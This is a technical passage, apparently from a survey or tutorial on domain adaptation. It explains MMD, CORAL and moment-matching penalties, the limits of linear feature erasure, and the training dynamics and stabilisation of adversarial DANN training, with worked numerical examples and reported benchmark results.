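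Both estimates compare every pair, so their computation time grows with the square of the sample size. Gretton and colleagues also give an estimate whose computation time grows linearly. It divides the features into groups containing two from each domain, computes k(s₁, s₂) + k(t₁, t₂) − k(s₁, t₂) − k(s₂, t₁) for each group, and averages the results. This estimate is also unbiased, but it has a higher variance because it leaves out most of the pairs.

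### Characteristic and linear kernels

A kernel is characteristic if different distributions always have different mean embeddings. With such a kernel, MMD is zero only when the distributions are equal. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, as is the Laplace kernel, which decays exponentially with distance. A polynomial kernel of degree two is not characteristic. Gretton and colleagues note that it cannot distinguish distributions with the same mean and variance but different kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are.

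With the linear kernel, k(z, z′) = z·z′, φ(z) is just z, so squared MMD is the squared distance between the two mean feature vectors. It is zero for the hospitals at ±1 and ±3, where the Gaussian kernel gave 0.93.

### Choosing the bandwidth

A characteristic kernel guarantees that MMD is above zero whenever the distributions differ, but not that it is large enough to be useful. Suppose the source features follow N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the target features follow N(m, 1). The difference between two draws from the same domain is normal with variance 2, and its average similarity under a Gaussian kernel is √(σ²/(σ² + 2)). For draws from different domains, the shift m multiplies this by exp(−m²/(2(σ² + 2))). Hence

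$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=2\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+2}}\left(1-\exp\!\left(-\frac{m^2}{2(\sigma^2+2)}\right)\right).$$

The table gives the squared MMD and its slope, the rate at which it changes with m. The last column uses the average of the other two kernels. Squared MMD is linear in the kernel, so each entry in that column is the average of the other two in its row.

| | σ = 1 | σ = 10 | Average of both kernels |
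|---|---|---|---|
| Squared MMD at m = 1 | 0.177 | 0.010 | 0.093 |
| Slope at m = 1 | 0.33 | 0.019 | 0.17 |
| Squared MMD at m = 10 | 1.15 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| Slope at m = 10 | 0.0000002 | 0.12 | 0.059 |

At m = 10 the narrow kernel gives a large penalty but almost no gradient, because every cross-domain pair has a similarity near zero and moving the domains slightly closer barely changes that. DANN's Jensen-Shannon divergence has the same problem, but here a wider kernel solves it. At m = 1, however, the wide kernel's slope is 17 times smaller than the narrow kernel's. In both cases, the mixture's slope is about half that of the better kernel.

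An MMD value is hard to interpret without the bandwidth. At m = 1, squared MMD is 0.177 with σ = 1 and 0.010 with σ = 10, but the best classifier has a 31% error rate in both cases, for a proxy A-distance of 0.77. If the bandwidth is fixed, an encoder can lower the penalty just by shrinking its features, as with the Wasserstein distance. Dividing every feature by 10 at σ = 1 gives the same MMD as leaving the features alone and setting σ = 10.

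Gretton and colleagues point out that MMD vanishes as σ goes to zero, because no two distinct points are then similar, and as σ goes to infinity, because all points are. As a compromise, they set σ to the median distance between points in the pooled sample, a choice now known as the median heuristic. In the example, this gives a σ of about 1.1 at m = 1 and about 5 at m = 10, where the slope is 0.11. Recomputing the median during training makes the bandwidth scale with the features, so shrinking them no longer reduces the penalty.

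The choice of bandwidth does not always matter. Rozantsev, Salzmann and Fua (2016), in *Beyond Sharing Weights for Deep Domain Adaptation*, found their results insensitive to it and set it to 1 throughout. This may be partly because an encoder can adjust the scale of its features to suit the kernel.

### From one layer to several

An MMD penalty needs no extra network. Each training step estimates squared MMD from a batch of features from each domain, and because the kernel is differentiable, ordinary backpropagation can compute the penalty's gradient.

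Ghifary, Kleijn and Zhang (2014), in *Domain Adaptive Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, describe their work as the first study of MMD in neural networks. Their model, DaNN (not to be confused with DANN), had one hidden layer of 256 units and used a Gaussian kernel. They trained it by alternating task-loss updates on small batches with penalty updates on the full dataset.

Tzeng, Hoffman and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Domain Confusion*, applied the idea to AlexNet, a 2012 image network with five convolutional and three fully connected layers. Their method, DDC, adds one narrow layer after the second fully connected layer and penalises the distance between the domains' mean features there, which amounts to using a linear kernel. They also used MMD to choose the new layer's position and width. They placed it where MMD between the domains' pretrained features was lowest, and set its width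 to 256, which gave the lowest MMD among widths from 64 to 4,096. That width was not the best on the test set, but it did better than the extremes. They set λ to 0.25, warning that too high a value would leave all points too close together.

With Amazon product photos as the source and webcam images as the target, DDC reached 59.4% accuracy, against 52.2% for the best earlier method in their comparison. Much of this gain probably came from training the network on the source images rather than from the penalty. When Long, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Transferable Features with Deep Adaptation Networks*, fine-tuned AlexNet without any penalty, it scored 61.6% on this task, and their own implementation of DDC, with a Gaussian kernel, scored 61.8%. (Both figures are higher than the original because they used more source images.)

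Their own method, DAN, penalises the sum of the squared MMDs at all three fully connected layers. These layers are the most specialised to the training data, and Long and colleagues argue that adapting only one leaves domain differences in the others. The kernel is a weighted mixture of 33 Gaussians, with bandwidth parameters spaced by factors of √2 from 1/256 to 256 times the median heuristic's value. The weights act as an adversary, though a far smaller one than DANN's discriminator. Training alternates between updating the network to reduce MMD and updating the weights to make MMD as large as possible relative to the variance of its estimate.

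On Office-31, average accuracy was 70.1% without a penalty and 72.9% with DAN. It was 71.1% or 71.3% with the kernel mixture on a single layer, depending on the layer, and 71.5% with a single kernel on all three layers, so mixing kernels and penalising several layers contributed about equally. On two tasks, the proxy A-distance was lower for DAN's features than for the unpenalised network's, but both were higher than for the raw images. As with mSDA on the Amazon reviews, features can become more useful even as they make the domains easier to tell apart.

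Since DAN's penalty is a sum, it treats each layer separately. Long, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Transfer Learning with Joint Adaptation Networks*, replaced the sum with a single MMD whose kernel is a product over layers,

$$k(x,x')=\prod_{\ell}k_\ell\big(z_\ell,z_\ell'\big),$$

where z_ℓ is the output of layer ℓ for the image x. Two images now count as similar only if they are similar in every adapted layer, including the last, which holds the predicted class probabilities. If an image of a mug and an image of a stapler have similar features but the network confidently predicts different classes, the product is smaller than the feature similarity alone, and the penalty does less to pull them together.

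The team presents this method, JAN, as matching the joint distribution of inputs and labels, with the layer outputs standing in for both. This substitution is only as good as the network's predictions. No target labels enter the penalty, so a target image that the network misclassifies is matched with source images of the wrong class. If the distributions of the earliest adapted layer matched exactly, the joint distributions would match too, because every later layer is the same fixed function of that layer in both domains. JAN's product can therefore help only because matching is imperfect in practice, by changing which differences count most.

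A variant, JAN-A, adds layers to the penalty and trains them to maximise it, because a kernel with too small a bandwidth gives vanishing gradients and standard kernels may capture differences between complex images poorly. The table shows the average accuracy, in per cent, that Long and colleagues report on Office-31 with AlexNet and with ResNet, a newer 50-layer network.

| Penalty | AlexNet | ResNet |
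|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1 | 76.1 |
| DDC | 70.6 | 78.3 |
| DAN | 72.9 | 80.4 |
| DANN | 74.3 | 82.2 |
| JAN | 76.0 | 84.3 |
| JAN-A | 76.3 | 84.6 |

These results are now mainly of historical interest, and the team took some of the figures for rival methods from other papers instead of rerunning them. ResNet with no penalty did as well as AlexNet with JAN. On another benchmark, ImageCLEF-DA, DAN raised ResNet's average accuracy from 80.7% to 82.5% but lowered accuracy on three of the six tasks. JAN improved accuracy on all six, for an average of 85.8%.

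All of these networks use the same encoder for both domains. Rozantsev and colleagues gave each domain its own encoder. They used one penalty to keep corresponding weights close to a linear transformation of each other, and an MMD penalty on the final features. They report higher accuracy than with shared weights and conclude that forcing features to be invariant harms a network's ability to separate classes. But the MMD penalty still pushes their final features to match across domains, so the experiments test the effect of sharing an encoder more than the effect of invariance.

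### Why MMD loses power in high dimension

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference. In one dimension MMD does this well, but neural features often have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, show what happens when the extra dimensions carry no information about the domain. Let both domains be standard normal in d dimensions, except that the target's mean is shifted by 1 in the first coordinate. The best classifier uses only that coordinate and is wrong 31% of the time, whatever d is. Their general formula reduces in this case to

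$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=2\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+2}\right)^{d/2}\left(1-\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{2(\sigma^2+2)}\right)\right).$$

With σ = 1, squared MMD falls from 0.177 in one dimension to 0.0013 in ten and about 4 × 10⁻²⁵ in a hundred. The median heuristic greatly slows this decline by making σ grow roughly as √d. With σ = √d, squared MMD is 0.033 in ten dimensions and 0.0036 in a hundred, shrinking roughly as 1/d. In simulations, the power of the test fell with dimension at every bandwidth tried. The median heuristic worked best for normal distributions, but much larger bandwidths did better for Laplace distributions with a Laplace kernel.

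Reddi and colleagues reconcile this with Gretton and colleagues' result that the error in estimating squared MMD shrinks as 1/√n regardless of dimension. The estimate stays accurate to within a given margin, but squared MMD itself shrinks as dimension grows, until it is smaller than that margin. They add that some earlier experiments appeared to show little loss of power because the means differed in every coordinate, so adding dimensions made the domains easier to tell apart.

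The loss also affects some kinds of difference more than others. The squared distance between two standard normal vectors in d dimensions has mean 2d and standard deviation √(8d). In 10,000 dimensions, the mean is 20,000 and the standard deviation is about 283, so nearly all pairs are about equally far apart. Over such a narrow range, the Gaussian kernel is almost linear in the squared distance, and a kernel that is exactly linear in the squared distance compares only the means.

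*Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) shows how the differences MMD can detect depend on the amount of data. Let p be the dimension and N the total number of examples from both domains. If N grows more slowly than √p, MMD detects only differences in the means and in the total variance (the sum of the variances of all features). If N grows more slowly than p^1.5, it mainly detects differences in means and covariances. If N grows more slowly than p^3.5, it mainly detects differences in moments up to the fourth, which include kurtosis. *Two Sample Testing in High Dimension via Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2021) likewise finds that differences in mean and variance dominate those in higher moments.

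These growth rates give a rough scale, not exact thresholds. AlexNet's first two fully connected layers have 4,096 units each, so √p is 64 and p^1.5 is about 262,000. Office-31 has 4,652 images, so at that width even a characteristic kernel applied to the whole dataset would mostly detect differences in means and covariances. A single training batch is smaller and gives a noisier estimate, although training averages over many batches.

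The theory assumes that the variance is spread over a number of directions that grows with p. If a network's features vary mainly along a few directions, the effective dimension is lower and MMD should lose less power. Under the theory, a narrow layer also helps. DDC's has 256 units, so p^1.5 is 4,096, slightly less than the number of images in Office-31.

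## CORAL and moment matching: comparing means and covariances

In high dimensions, even MMD with a Gaussian kernel mostly detects differences in means and covariances. Correlation alignment (CORAL) compares covariances directly, with no kernel to choose and no second network to train. A covariance matrix contains the variance of each feature and a measure of how each pair of features varies together.

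### Linear CORAL

The original version of CORAL works on fixed features and does not train an encoder. It transforms the source features so that their covariance matrix equals the target's, then trains a classifier on them. *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Sun, Feng and Saenko, 2016) gives the example of a target domain of Western films, where most people wear hats. "Head" and "hat" features are therefore correlated in the target, and the transformation gives the source features the same correlation.

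Let D_S be the matrix of source features, with one example per row, and let C_S and C_T be the two covariance matrices. After rescaling every feature to mean 0 and variance 1 in each domain, the method computes

$$D_S^{*}=D_S\,C_S^{-1/2}\,C_T^{1/2}.$$

Multiplying by C_S^(−1/2) whitens the source features, making them uncorrelated with unit variance. Multiplying by C_T^(1/2) then recolours them, giving them the target's covariance.

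Suppose the source has four scans with features (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the target has four with features (1, 1), (−1, −1), (2, −2) and (−2, 2). Dividing the sums of squares and products by n − 1 = 3 gives

$$C_S=\begin{pmatrix}10/3&2\\2&10/3\end{pmatrix},\qquad C_T=\begin{pmatrix}10/3&-2\\-2&10/3\end{pmatrix}.$$

The variances are already equal, so the initial rescaling changes nothing. The source features vary most in the direction where both rise together, and the target features vary most in the direction where one rises as the other falls. Whitening and recolouring the source halves distances in the first direction and doubles them in the second. The scan at (2, 2) moves to (1, 1) and the scan at (1, −1) moves to (2, −2), so the source matches the target exactly.

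But the covariances do not determine which transformation is right. Flipping the sign of the second feature also turns the source into an exact copy of the target, and it sends (2, 2) to (2, −2) instead of (1, 1). If the hospitals differ by such a flip, linear CORAL matches the distributions perfectly but pairs the wrong scans.

Real features often have no variance in some directions, which makes whitening impossible, so Sun and colleagues add the identity matrix to both covariances. The whole method takes four lines of code and ran in under a minute on a laptop with 4,096 features. They argue that whitening both domains fails because the two domains' data are likely to lie in different subspaces. Moving the source to the target worked better than the reverse, and they suggest that the classifier then benefits from both the source's labels and the target's structure.

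### The Deep CORAL loss

Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, turned the difference between the covariances into a penalty for training the encoder:

$$L_{\text{CORAL}}=\frac{1}{4d^2}\,\|C_S-C_T\|_F^2.$$

Here d is the number of features, and the squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the squared entries of the matrix. Each training step computes the covariances from the current batch. For a source feature vector z_i in a batch of n_S source examples with mean z̄_S, the gradient is

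$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{CORAL}}}{\partial z_i}=\frac{1}{d^2(n_S-1)}\,(C_S-C_T)(z_i-\bar z_S).$$

For a target example the formula is the same with the opposite sign and the target's own mean and batch size.

In the example with eight scans, C_S − C_T has zeros on the diagonal and 4 in the other two places. The squares add up to 32, so the loss is 32/16 = 2. The gradient at the source scan (2, 2) is (0.67, 0.67), so gradient descent moves it towards the mean. At (1, −1) the gradient is (−0.33, 0.33), and gradient descent moves the scan outwards. These are the directions in which linear CORAL moved the same scans, but now the target scans move too, each in the way that makes its domain more like the source. (In a real network the features move together, because they all depend on the encoder's weights.)

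Shrinking the features lowers the CORAL penalty, as it does with MMD at a fixed bandwidth. Halving every feature divides the covariances by 4 and the penalty by 16.

Sun and Saenko applied the penalty to AlexNet's last layer, whose 31 outputs are the class scores for Office-31. They chose λ so that the task loss and the CORAL loss were roughly equal at the end of training. Average accuracy was 72.1%, compared with 70.1% without a penalty and 70.4% with linear CORAL. DAN scored 71.3%, but Sun and Saenko restricted it to one layer. Its three-layer version reached 72.9% in Long and colleagues' tests. With Amazon photos as the source and webcam images as the target, the covariance distance was more than 100 times larger after training without the penalty than after training with it.

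A covariance matrix for 31 features has 496 distinct entries, which a batch of 128 images can estimate reasonably well. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 final features, which give about 2.1 million distinct entries. When the batch is small relative to the number of features, much of the loss is sampling noise. Even if the features in both domains are independent standard normal variables, the batch loss averages about 1/(2(n − 1)), or 0.016 with n = 32 examples per domain. Napoli (2026), in *Variance-reduced Domain Adaptation using Paired Sampling*, describes both CORAL and MMD estimates as extremely noisy in small batches.

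### Matching the means as well

Computing a covariance involves subtracting the mean, so the Deep CORAL loss doesn't change when all of a domain's features shift by the same amount. Suppose a feature is −1 for healthy patients and +1 for pneumonia patients, and the target hospital's scanner adds 3 to it. If the class proportions are equal in the two hospitals, so are the variances, and the loss is zero. But a head that predicts pneumonia when the feature is above 0 now predicts it for every patient in the target hospital. Linear CORAL avoids this by centring each domain's features before transforming them, which Deep CORAL does not do.

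Many current implementations add a comparison of means. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, introduced DomainBed, a widely used testbed for domain generalisation, and describe its CORAL as matching both the mean and the covariance. A loss of this kind is

$$L=\frac{1}{d}\,\|\mu_S-\mu_T\|^2+\frac{1}{d^2}\,\|C_S-C_T\|_F^2,$$

where μ_S and μ_T are the mean feature vectors. In the scanner example it equals 9, and its gradient pulls the two hospitals together.

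Adding the distance between means, which DDC used as its only penalty, makes this a different method. Wang and colleagues predict and observe that the two versions behave differently as the penalty grows stronger. Readers can't tell from the name alone which version a paper uses. Napoli, for example, defines CORAL by covariances only, in a paper whose experiments run on DomainBed.

### Polynomial kernels and higher moments

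Sun and colleagues note that CORAL's objective is similar to MMD with the polynomial kernel k(z, z′) = (1 + z·z′)². Expanding the square gives

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=2\,\|\mu_S-\mu_T\|^2+\|M_S-M_T\|_F^2,\qquad M=\mathbb{E}[ZZ^\top].$$

The matrix M contains raw second moments (averages of products without subtracting the mean), so it equals the covariance matrix plus μμᵀ. If the means agree, only CORAL's covariance distance remains; otherwise, the difference in means enters both terms. For N(0, 1) and N(2, 1), the covariance-only loss is 0, the loss that also compares means is 4, and the squared MMD with this kernel is 8 + 16 = 24.

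*CPDA* explains that a polynomial kernel of degree p compares all moments up to order p. A Gaussian kernel compares a weighted sum of moments of all orders, with weights that depend on the bandwidth.

The central moment discrepancy (CMD) compares the orders one at a time. Zellinger, Lughofer and colleagues (2017), in *Central Moment Discrepancy (CMD) for Domain-Invariant Representation Learning*, define it for features that lie between two bounds a and b, such as the outputs of sigmoid units:

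$$\mathrm{CMD}_K=\frac{\|\mu_S-\mu_T\|}{b-a}+\sum_{k=2}^{K}\frac{\|c_k(S)-c_k(T)\|}{(b-a)^k}.$$

The vector c_k contains the k-th central moment of each feature, the average of (Z − μ)^k, which is the variance when k = 2. Orders 3 and 4 relate to skewness, a measure of asymmetry, and kurtosis. The default is K = 5.

Zellinger and colleagues prove that a full version of CMD, with every order and every product of different features, is zero only if the distributions are equal. The version used in training leaves out products of different features, so it takes little compute but is insensitive to correlations. In the example with eight scans, each feature takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 once in each domain. This version of CMD is therefore zero at every K, although the Deep CORAL loss is 2.

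On the Amazon reviews, average accuracy was 75.2% without a penalty, 78.1% with MMD and 79.8% with CMD. The team tuned λ and the bandwidth for MMD but used λ = 1 and K = 5 throughout for CMD, so tuning did not favour CMD. Values of K from 3 to 7 gave nearly the same accuracy, while K = 1 and K = 2 did worse on many of the tasks. On these data, going beyond means and variances helped, but moments above the third added little. *Moment-Based Domain Adaptation* (2020) gives each moment order its own weight and shows how to obtain an unbiased estimate by squaring the norms.

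### A hard case for all three penalties

Suppose the source feature follows N(0, 1), while the target feature is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, so the CORAL penalty is zero, even if it also compares means.

MMD with a Gaussian kernel of width 1 does detect a difference. The average similarity is 0.5774 between two source draws, 0.5677 between two target draws, and 0.5507 between a source draw and a target draw, so squared MMD is 0.5774 + 0.5677 − 2(0.5507), or about 0.044. Squared MMD is about the same for N(0, 1) and N(0.48, 1), which overlap so much that the best domain classifier is wrong 40% of the time. In the hard case the best domain classifier is never wrong, because target draws are always +1 or −1 and a draw from the normal source has zero probability of being exactly either value.

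A nonlinear discriminator can come close to this. A rule that labels an example as target when its feature is within 0.1 of +1 or −1 is wrong on 4.8% of examples, which gives a proxy A-distance of 1.8. Logistic regression does no better than chance, so DANN with a linear discriminator fails here just as CORAL does.

The first nonzero term in CMD is at order 4, where the central moment is 3 in the source and 1 in the target. But CMD's weights shrink quickly as the order increases. If the network clips features to between −4 and 4, then b − a is 8, and the difference adds only 2/8⁴, about 0.0005, to the penalty. At λ = 1 this would hardly affect training.

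### The LEACE theorem and what equal covariances add

Logistic regression fails in the hard case because the two domains have equal means. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves that if every class has the same mean feature vector, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor, for any convex loss, including cross-entropy. Here the classes are the domains.

To see why, suppose a linear discriminator gives each example the score w·z + b. If the loss is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that the average loss over a domain is at least the loss at that domain's average score. The average scores are w·μ_S + b and w·μ_T + b, which are equal if the means are equal. The discriminator therefore does no better than a constant predictor that gives every example this score.

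The converse holds for cross-entropy. At the best constant predictor, the slope of the loss with respect to w is proportional to μ_S − μ_T, so if the means differ, a small change in w lowers the loss. DANN with a logistic-regression discriminator and DDC's comparison of means therefore both reach their optimum exactly when the means agree. Covariance-only CORAL ignores the means, so its loss is zero for N(0, 1) and N(10, 1), even though a linear classifier separates them almost perfectly.

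The theorem concerns expected loss, so it does not rule out every useful linear rule. In the hard case, a threshold set by hand just below 1 correctly identifies the domain 67% of the time. He, Li and colleagues (2026) add in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a linear score may still rank the classes better than chance even when their means are equal. They also note that equalising the means on one sample does not guarantee equal means on new data. The same is true of a penalty that matches means batch by batch.

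Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, extended the theorem to polynomials. If all moments up to order N agree across classes, no polynomial predictor of degree N beats a constant one, and for cross-entropy the converse also holds. So if the classes have equal means and covariances, no linear or quadratic predictor beats a constant one. The hospitals at ±1 and ±3 have equal means, but z² is 1 in one and 9 in the other, so a quadratic predictor separates them. *MANCE* (2026) reports that such differences also occur in trained networks, where a nonlinear classifier can still recover the class from differences in covariance after the class means are equalised.

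In the hard case, z² averages 1 in both domains, and quadratic predictors fail to tell them apart. A polynomial of degree 4 can, because (z² − 1)² is always 0 in the target and averages 2 in the source.

Deep networks can use such higher-order differences. Quirke and Belrose edited CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photos in ten classes, so that all classes had the same mean and covariance. Simple feedforward networks learned more slowly on the edited images. With two more advanced architectures, Swin and ConvNeXt, the loss stayed high for about 16 epochs and then dropped sharply, ending lower than on the original images. However, the editing applied a different transformation to each class, which can leave information about the class in the images. Linear CORAL transforms only the source, so it could leave information about the domain in the same way.

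### The three penalties compared

The penalties differ greatly in how much tuning they need. For DANN, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz searched over λ, separate learning rates for the encoder and the discriminator, the number of discriminator updates per encoder update, and several other settings. For MMD, they searched only over the penalty's weight. MMD also needs a bandwidth, but a fixed mixture of kernels can avoid the need to search for one. Napoli's mixture has five Gaussians, with σ ranging from about 0.2 to 22.

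The figures in the table are for computing the penalty once, excluding backpropagation, with d = 2,048 features and n = 32 examples per domain. DANN's figure is for Ganin and Lempitsky's discriminator, which has two hidden layers of 1,024 units. CORAL's figure is for computing both covariance matrices in full. The polynomial-kernel form, applied to centred features, gives the same loss from inner products between examples and needs only about 4 million multiplications. All these figures are small compared with the roughly 4 billion multiplications a ResNet-50 needs to process a single image.

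| | DANN | MMD with a Gaussian kernel | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic class | Functions that the discriminator network can represent | Functions of limited norm in the kernel's function space | Quadratic functions of features centred within each domain, plus linear functions if it also matches means |
| Differences it misses | Those too complex for the discriminator, or that it has not yet learned | None in principle; in practice, those much finer than the bandwidth and, in high dimensions, most differences in higher moments | Everything beyond second moments, and shifts in the mean unless it also matches means |
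| Settings to tune | λ and its schedule; the discriminator's size, learning rate, regularisation and number of updates | λ and the bandwidth, or a mixture of bandwidths | λ |
| Cost per batch | Proportional to n times the discriminator's size; about 200 million multiplications | Proportional to n²d; about 4 million | Proportional to nd²; about 270 million |

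## How the penalties behave under gradient descent

DANN's discriminator keeps changing while the encoder responds to it, so the two can cycle instead of converging. MMD and CORAL have no discriminator, but their estimates are noisy on the small batches used in training, and the encoder can lower either penalty just by shrinking its features.

### DANN as a three-player game

DANN has no single loss that all its networks lower. Acuna and colleagues therefore describe it as a game with three players, in which each network controls only its own weights and has its own cost. In the notation used earlier, the costs of the head, the encoder and the discriminator are

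$$J_h=L_y,\qquad J_g=L_y-\lambda L_d,\qquad J_q=L_d.$$

The discriminator's loss L_d enters the last two costs with opposite signs. (The team's general version also covers f-DAL, where the penalty depends on the head's prediction and so appears in the head's cost too.)

A Nash equilibrium is a setting of the weights at which no player can lower its loss by changing only its own weights. Finding such a point is rarely possible with neural networks, so the analysis concerns local equilibria, where no player can lower its loss by making a small change to its own weights.

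Even a true equilibrium may not attract gradient descent. In an example from the paper, the head, the encoder and the discriminator have one weight each, called a, b and c. The head and the encoder share the cost J = ½(a² + 4ab + b² − c²), and the discriminator's cost is −J. The only equilibrium is at a = b = c = 0, where changing a alone or b alone raises J. But changing them together, to a = −1 and b = 1, lowers J from 0 to −1. Gradient descent changes both at once, so it moves away from this equilibrium when started at almost any nearby point. The paper's convergence results assume a stricter kind of equilibrium, which excludes this example.

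### Why gradient descent can cycle

The three gradients can be stacked into one vector v(w), so that a training step with learning rate η is w ← w − ηv(w). Near an equilibrium, the outcome depends on the Jacobian of v, the matrix of its derivatives. With a single loss, this matrix is symmetric and its eigenvalues are real, so the weights move straight towards the stationary point or straight away from it along each eigenvector. In the game, the discriminator affects the encoder's gradient through the entry −λ ∂²L_d/∂θ_g∂θ_q, and the encoder affects the discriminator's gradient through the entry +∂²L_d/∂θ_q∂θ_g. The opposite signs make the matrix asymmetric, so its eigenvalues can be complex, which makes the weights rotate around the equilibrium.

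The smallest example has one encoder weight a, one discriminator weight b, λ = 1 and L_d = ab. The encoder raises L_d and the discriminator lowers it:

$$a\leftarrow a+\eta b,\qquad b\leftarrow b-\eta a.$$

The equilibrium is at a = b = 0, but each step multiplies the squared distance from it by 1 + η². With infinitely small steps, the weights would circle the equilibrium at a constant distance, but with η = 0.1 they spiral outwards and are 64% farther away after 100 steps. If the discriminator instead updates using the encoder's new weight, then for η below 2 the weights cycle around the equilibrium indefinitely, without escaping or converging.

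In a real network, each player's cost usually also curves upwards around the equilibrium, which pulls the weights inwards. Whether this pull overcomes the outward spiral depends on the learning rate. Let a ± ib now stand for a pair of eigenvalues of −∇v, where a is negative and measures the pull, while b measures the speed of rotation. Theorem 2 of the paper implies that whenever |b| is larger than |a|, training is stable only if

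$$\eta<\frac{-2a}{b^2-a^2}.$$

The proof replaces gradient descent with a differential equation that follows it closely,

$$\dot w=-v(w)-\frac{\eta}{2}\,\nabla v(w)\,v(w).$$

The last term comes from taking finite steps. It changes the real part of each eigenvalue from a to a + η(b² − a²)/2. The limit follows from requiring this new real part to stay negative.

The limit on the learning rate can be severe. Acuna and colleagues give an example with a task loss of w₁² + 2w₁w₂ + w₂² and a penalty of w₂² + 99w₂w₃ − w₃². The gradient dynamics have eigenvalues of −2 and about −3 ± 99i, so the learning rate must stay below about 0.0006 for gradient descent to be stable. The paper prints 0.0062, which does not follow from its formula. Without the term 99w₂w₃, which links the encoder to the discriminator, gradient descent would be stable up to a learning rate of 0.38.

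The theorem applies when training uses the full dataset and starts close to a strict equilibrium. The second condition is hard to check for a deep network, but the experiments broadly agree with the theorem. On handwritten digits, the most common optimisers were all unstable at high learning rates. Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, was the least stable and diverged at rates above 0.001.

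### Following the path more accurately

Gradient descent is the simplest numerical method for following the path defined by ẇ = −v(w). Acuna and colleagues replace it with Runge-Kutta methods, which follow the path more closely. The second-order version looks one step ahead and averages the two gradients:

$$w\leftarrow w-\frac{\eta}{2}\Big[v(w)+v\big(w-\eta v(w)\big)\Big].$$

In the two-weight example with η = 0.1, the distance from the equilibrium now grows by 0.1% in 100 steps instead of 64%. In the three-weight example, the largest stable learning rate rises elevenfold, from 0.0006 to about 0.0067, but each step requires twice as many gradient computations.

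The team tested the method on VisDA-2017, where the source is synthetic renderings of objects and the target is real photos. A version of f-DAL reached 72.9% accuracy after 29,500 iterations with a tuned standard optimiser, and 76.4% after 10,500 with Runge-Kutta. Each Runge-Kutta iteration took up to twice as long, so the saving in time was only about 30%. For DANN, accuracy rose from 71.7% to 73.8%. The f-DAL comparison better isolates the optimiser's effect, because only the optimiser and the learning rate changed, whereas the DANN run also used a larger batch.

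### Smoother minima and softer labels

Rangwani, Aithal and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Smoothness in Domain Adversarial Training*, steer gradient descent towards flat regions of the task loss, where small changes in the weights barely alter the loss. Their method, SDAT, first moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the task loss fastest, then computes the task gradient there and applies it to the original weights. SDAT leaves the adversarial term unchanged.

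Leaving the adversarial term alone proved essential. The team tried every combination on the Office-Home art-to-clipart task, using CDAN, a relative of DANN whose discriminator also receives the head's class predictions.

| What the method smooths | Target accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.3 |
| Task loss only (SDAT) | 55.7 |
| Adversarial loss only | 51.0 |
| Both | 54.9 |

Smoothing the adversarial loss made the discriminator worse at telling the domains apart, so the encoder was minimising a poorer estimate of the divergence. Across the 12 Office-Home tasks, SDAT raised CDAN's average accuracy from 68.4% to 69.5% with a ResNet-50 and from 79.3% to 82.4% with a vision transformer. On four of those tasks, it raised DANN's average accuracy by 1.0 point with the ResNet-50 and 3.3 points with the transformer. Rangwani and colleagues also found that stochastic gradient descent reached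 flatter minima and lower target error than Adam, so they give the same advice about Adam as Acuna and colleagues, but for a different reason.

Environment label smoothing (ELS) changes the discriminator's labels instead. In *Free Lunch for Domain Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) give each source example a label of γ, say 0.9, rather than 1, and each target example a label of 0.1 rather than 0. The discriminator then can't keep lowering its loss by becoming more confident. With an optimal discriminator, the encoder minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence between two mixtures, one with 90% source and 10% target features and one with the proportions reversed.

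Zhang and colleagues argue that these mixtures overlap even when the domains do not, which should prevent the discriminator's signal from vanishing. Overlap alone is not enough, because the divergence between the mixtures is 0.37 for any non-overlapping domains, however far apart they are, so an optimal discriminator still gives the encoder no gradient. The benefit must come from the imperfect discriminators that occur in practice. Zhang and colleagues also find that, in a simplified model where the encoder and discriminator take turns, ELS multiplies the largest safe learning rate by 1/(2γ − 1), which is 1.25 for γ = 0.9. The factor becomes infinite at γ = 0.5, where both domains have the same label and no penalty remains.

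On Office-31, ELS raised DANN's accuracy from 86.5% to 87.7%. On Rotating MNIST, where the source contains digits rotated by up to 45 degrees and seven target domains cover the other angles, average target accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.9%. (The paper reports 62.1% for ELS, but that average includes the source domain, unlike the other methods' averages.) ELS helped more when the domain labels were unreliable. On PACS, a set of photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches, ELS beat DANN by more than five points when only 20% of the domain labels were correct.

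The team also proposes lowering γ steadily, from 1 at the start of training to 1/M at the end, where M is the number of domains. By then the labels carry no information, so the penalty fades out. Ganin and Lempitsky's schedule for λ instead strengthens the penalty over time.

### Why small batches mislead MMD and CORAL

With MMD or CORAL, the whole network lowers a single loss, so there is no game and no rotation. The difficulty is in estimating that loss. The task loss is an average over examples, so a random batch gives the right gradient on average. DANN's discriminator loss has the same property while the discriminator is held fixed. MMD and CORAL square a difference between two averages, which multiplies examples together, so neither loss is a sum with one term per example. Napoli notes that this also rules out most standard methods for reducing gradient noise, which require such a sum.

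Let D be the true difference between the domains, either in mean embeddings or in covariances, and let D̂ be an unbiased estimate of it from one batch. The plug-in estimate of the loss, which simply puts D̂ in place of D, has the average

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat D\|^2=\|D\|^2+\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat D-D\|^2.$$

Noise in D̂ therefore does not cancel out. It adds to the loss.

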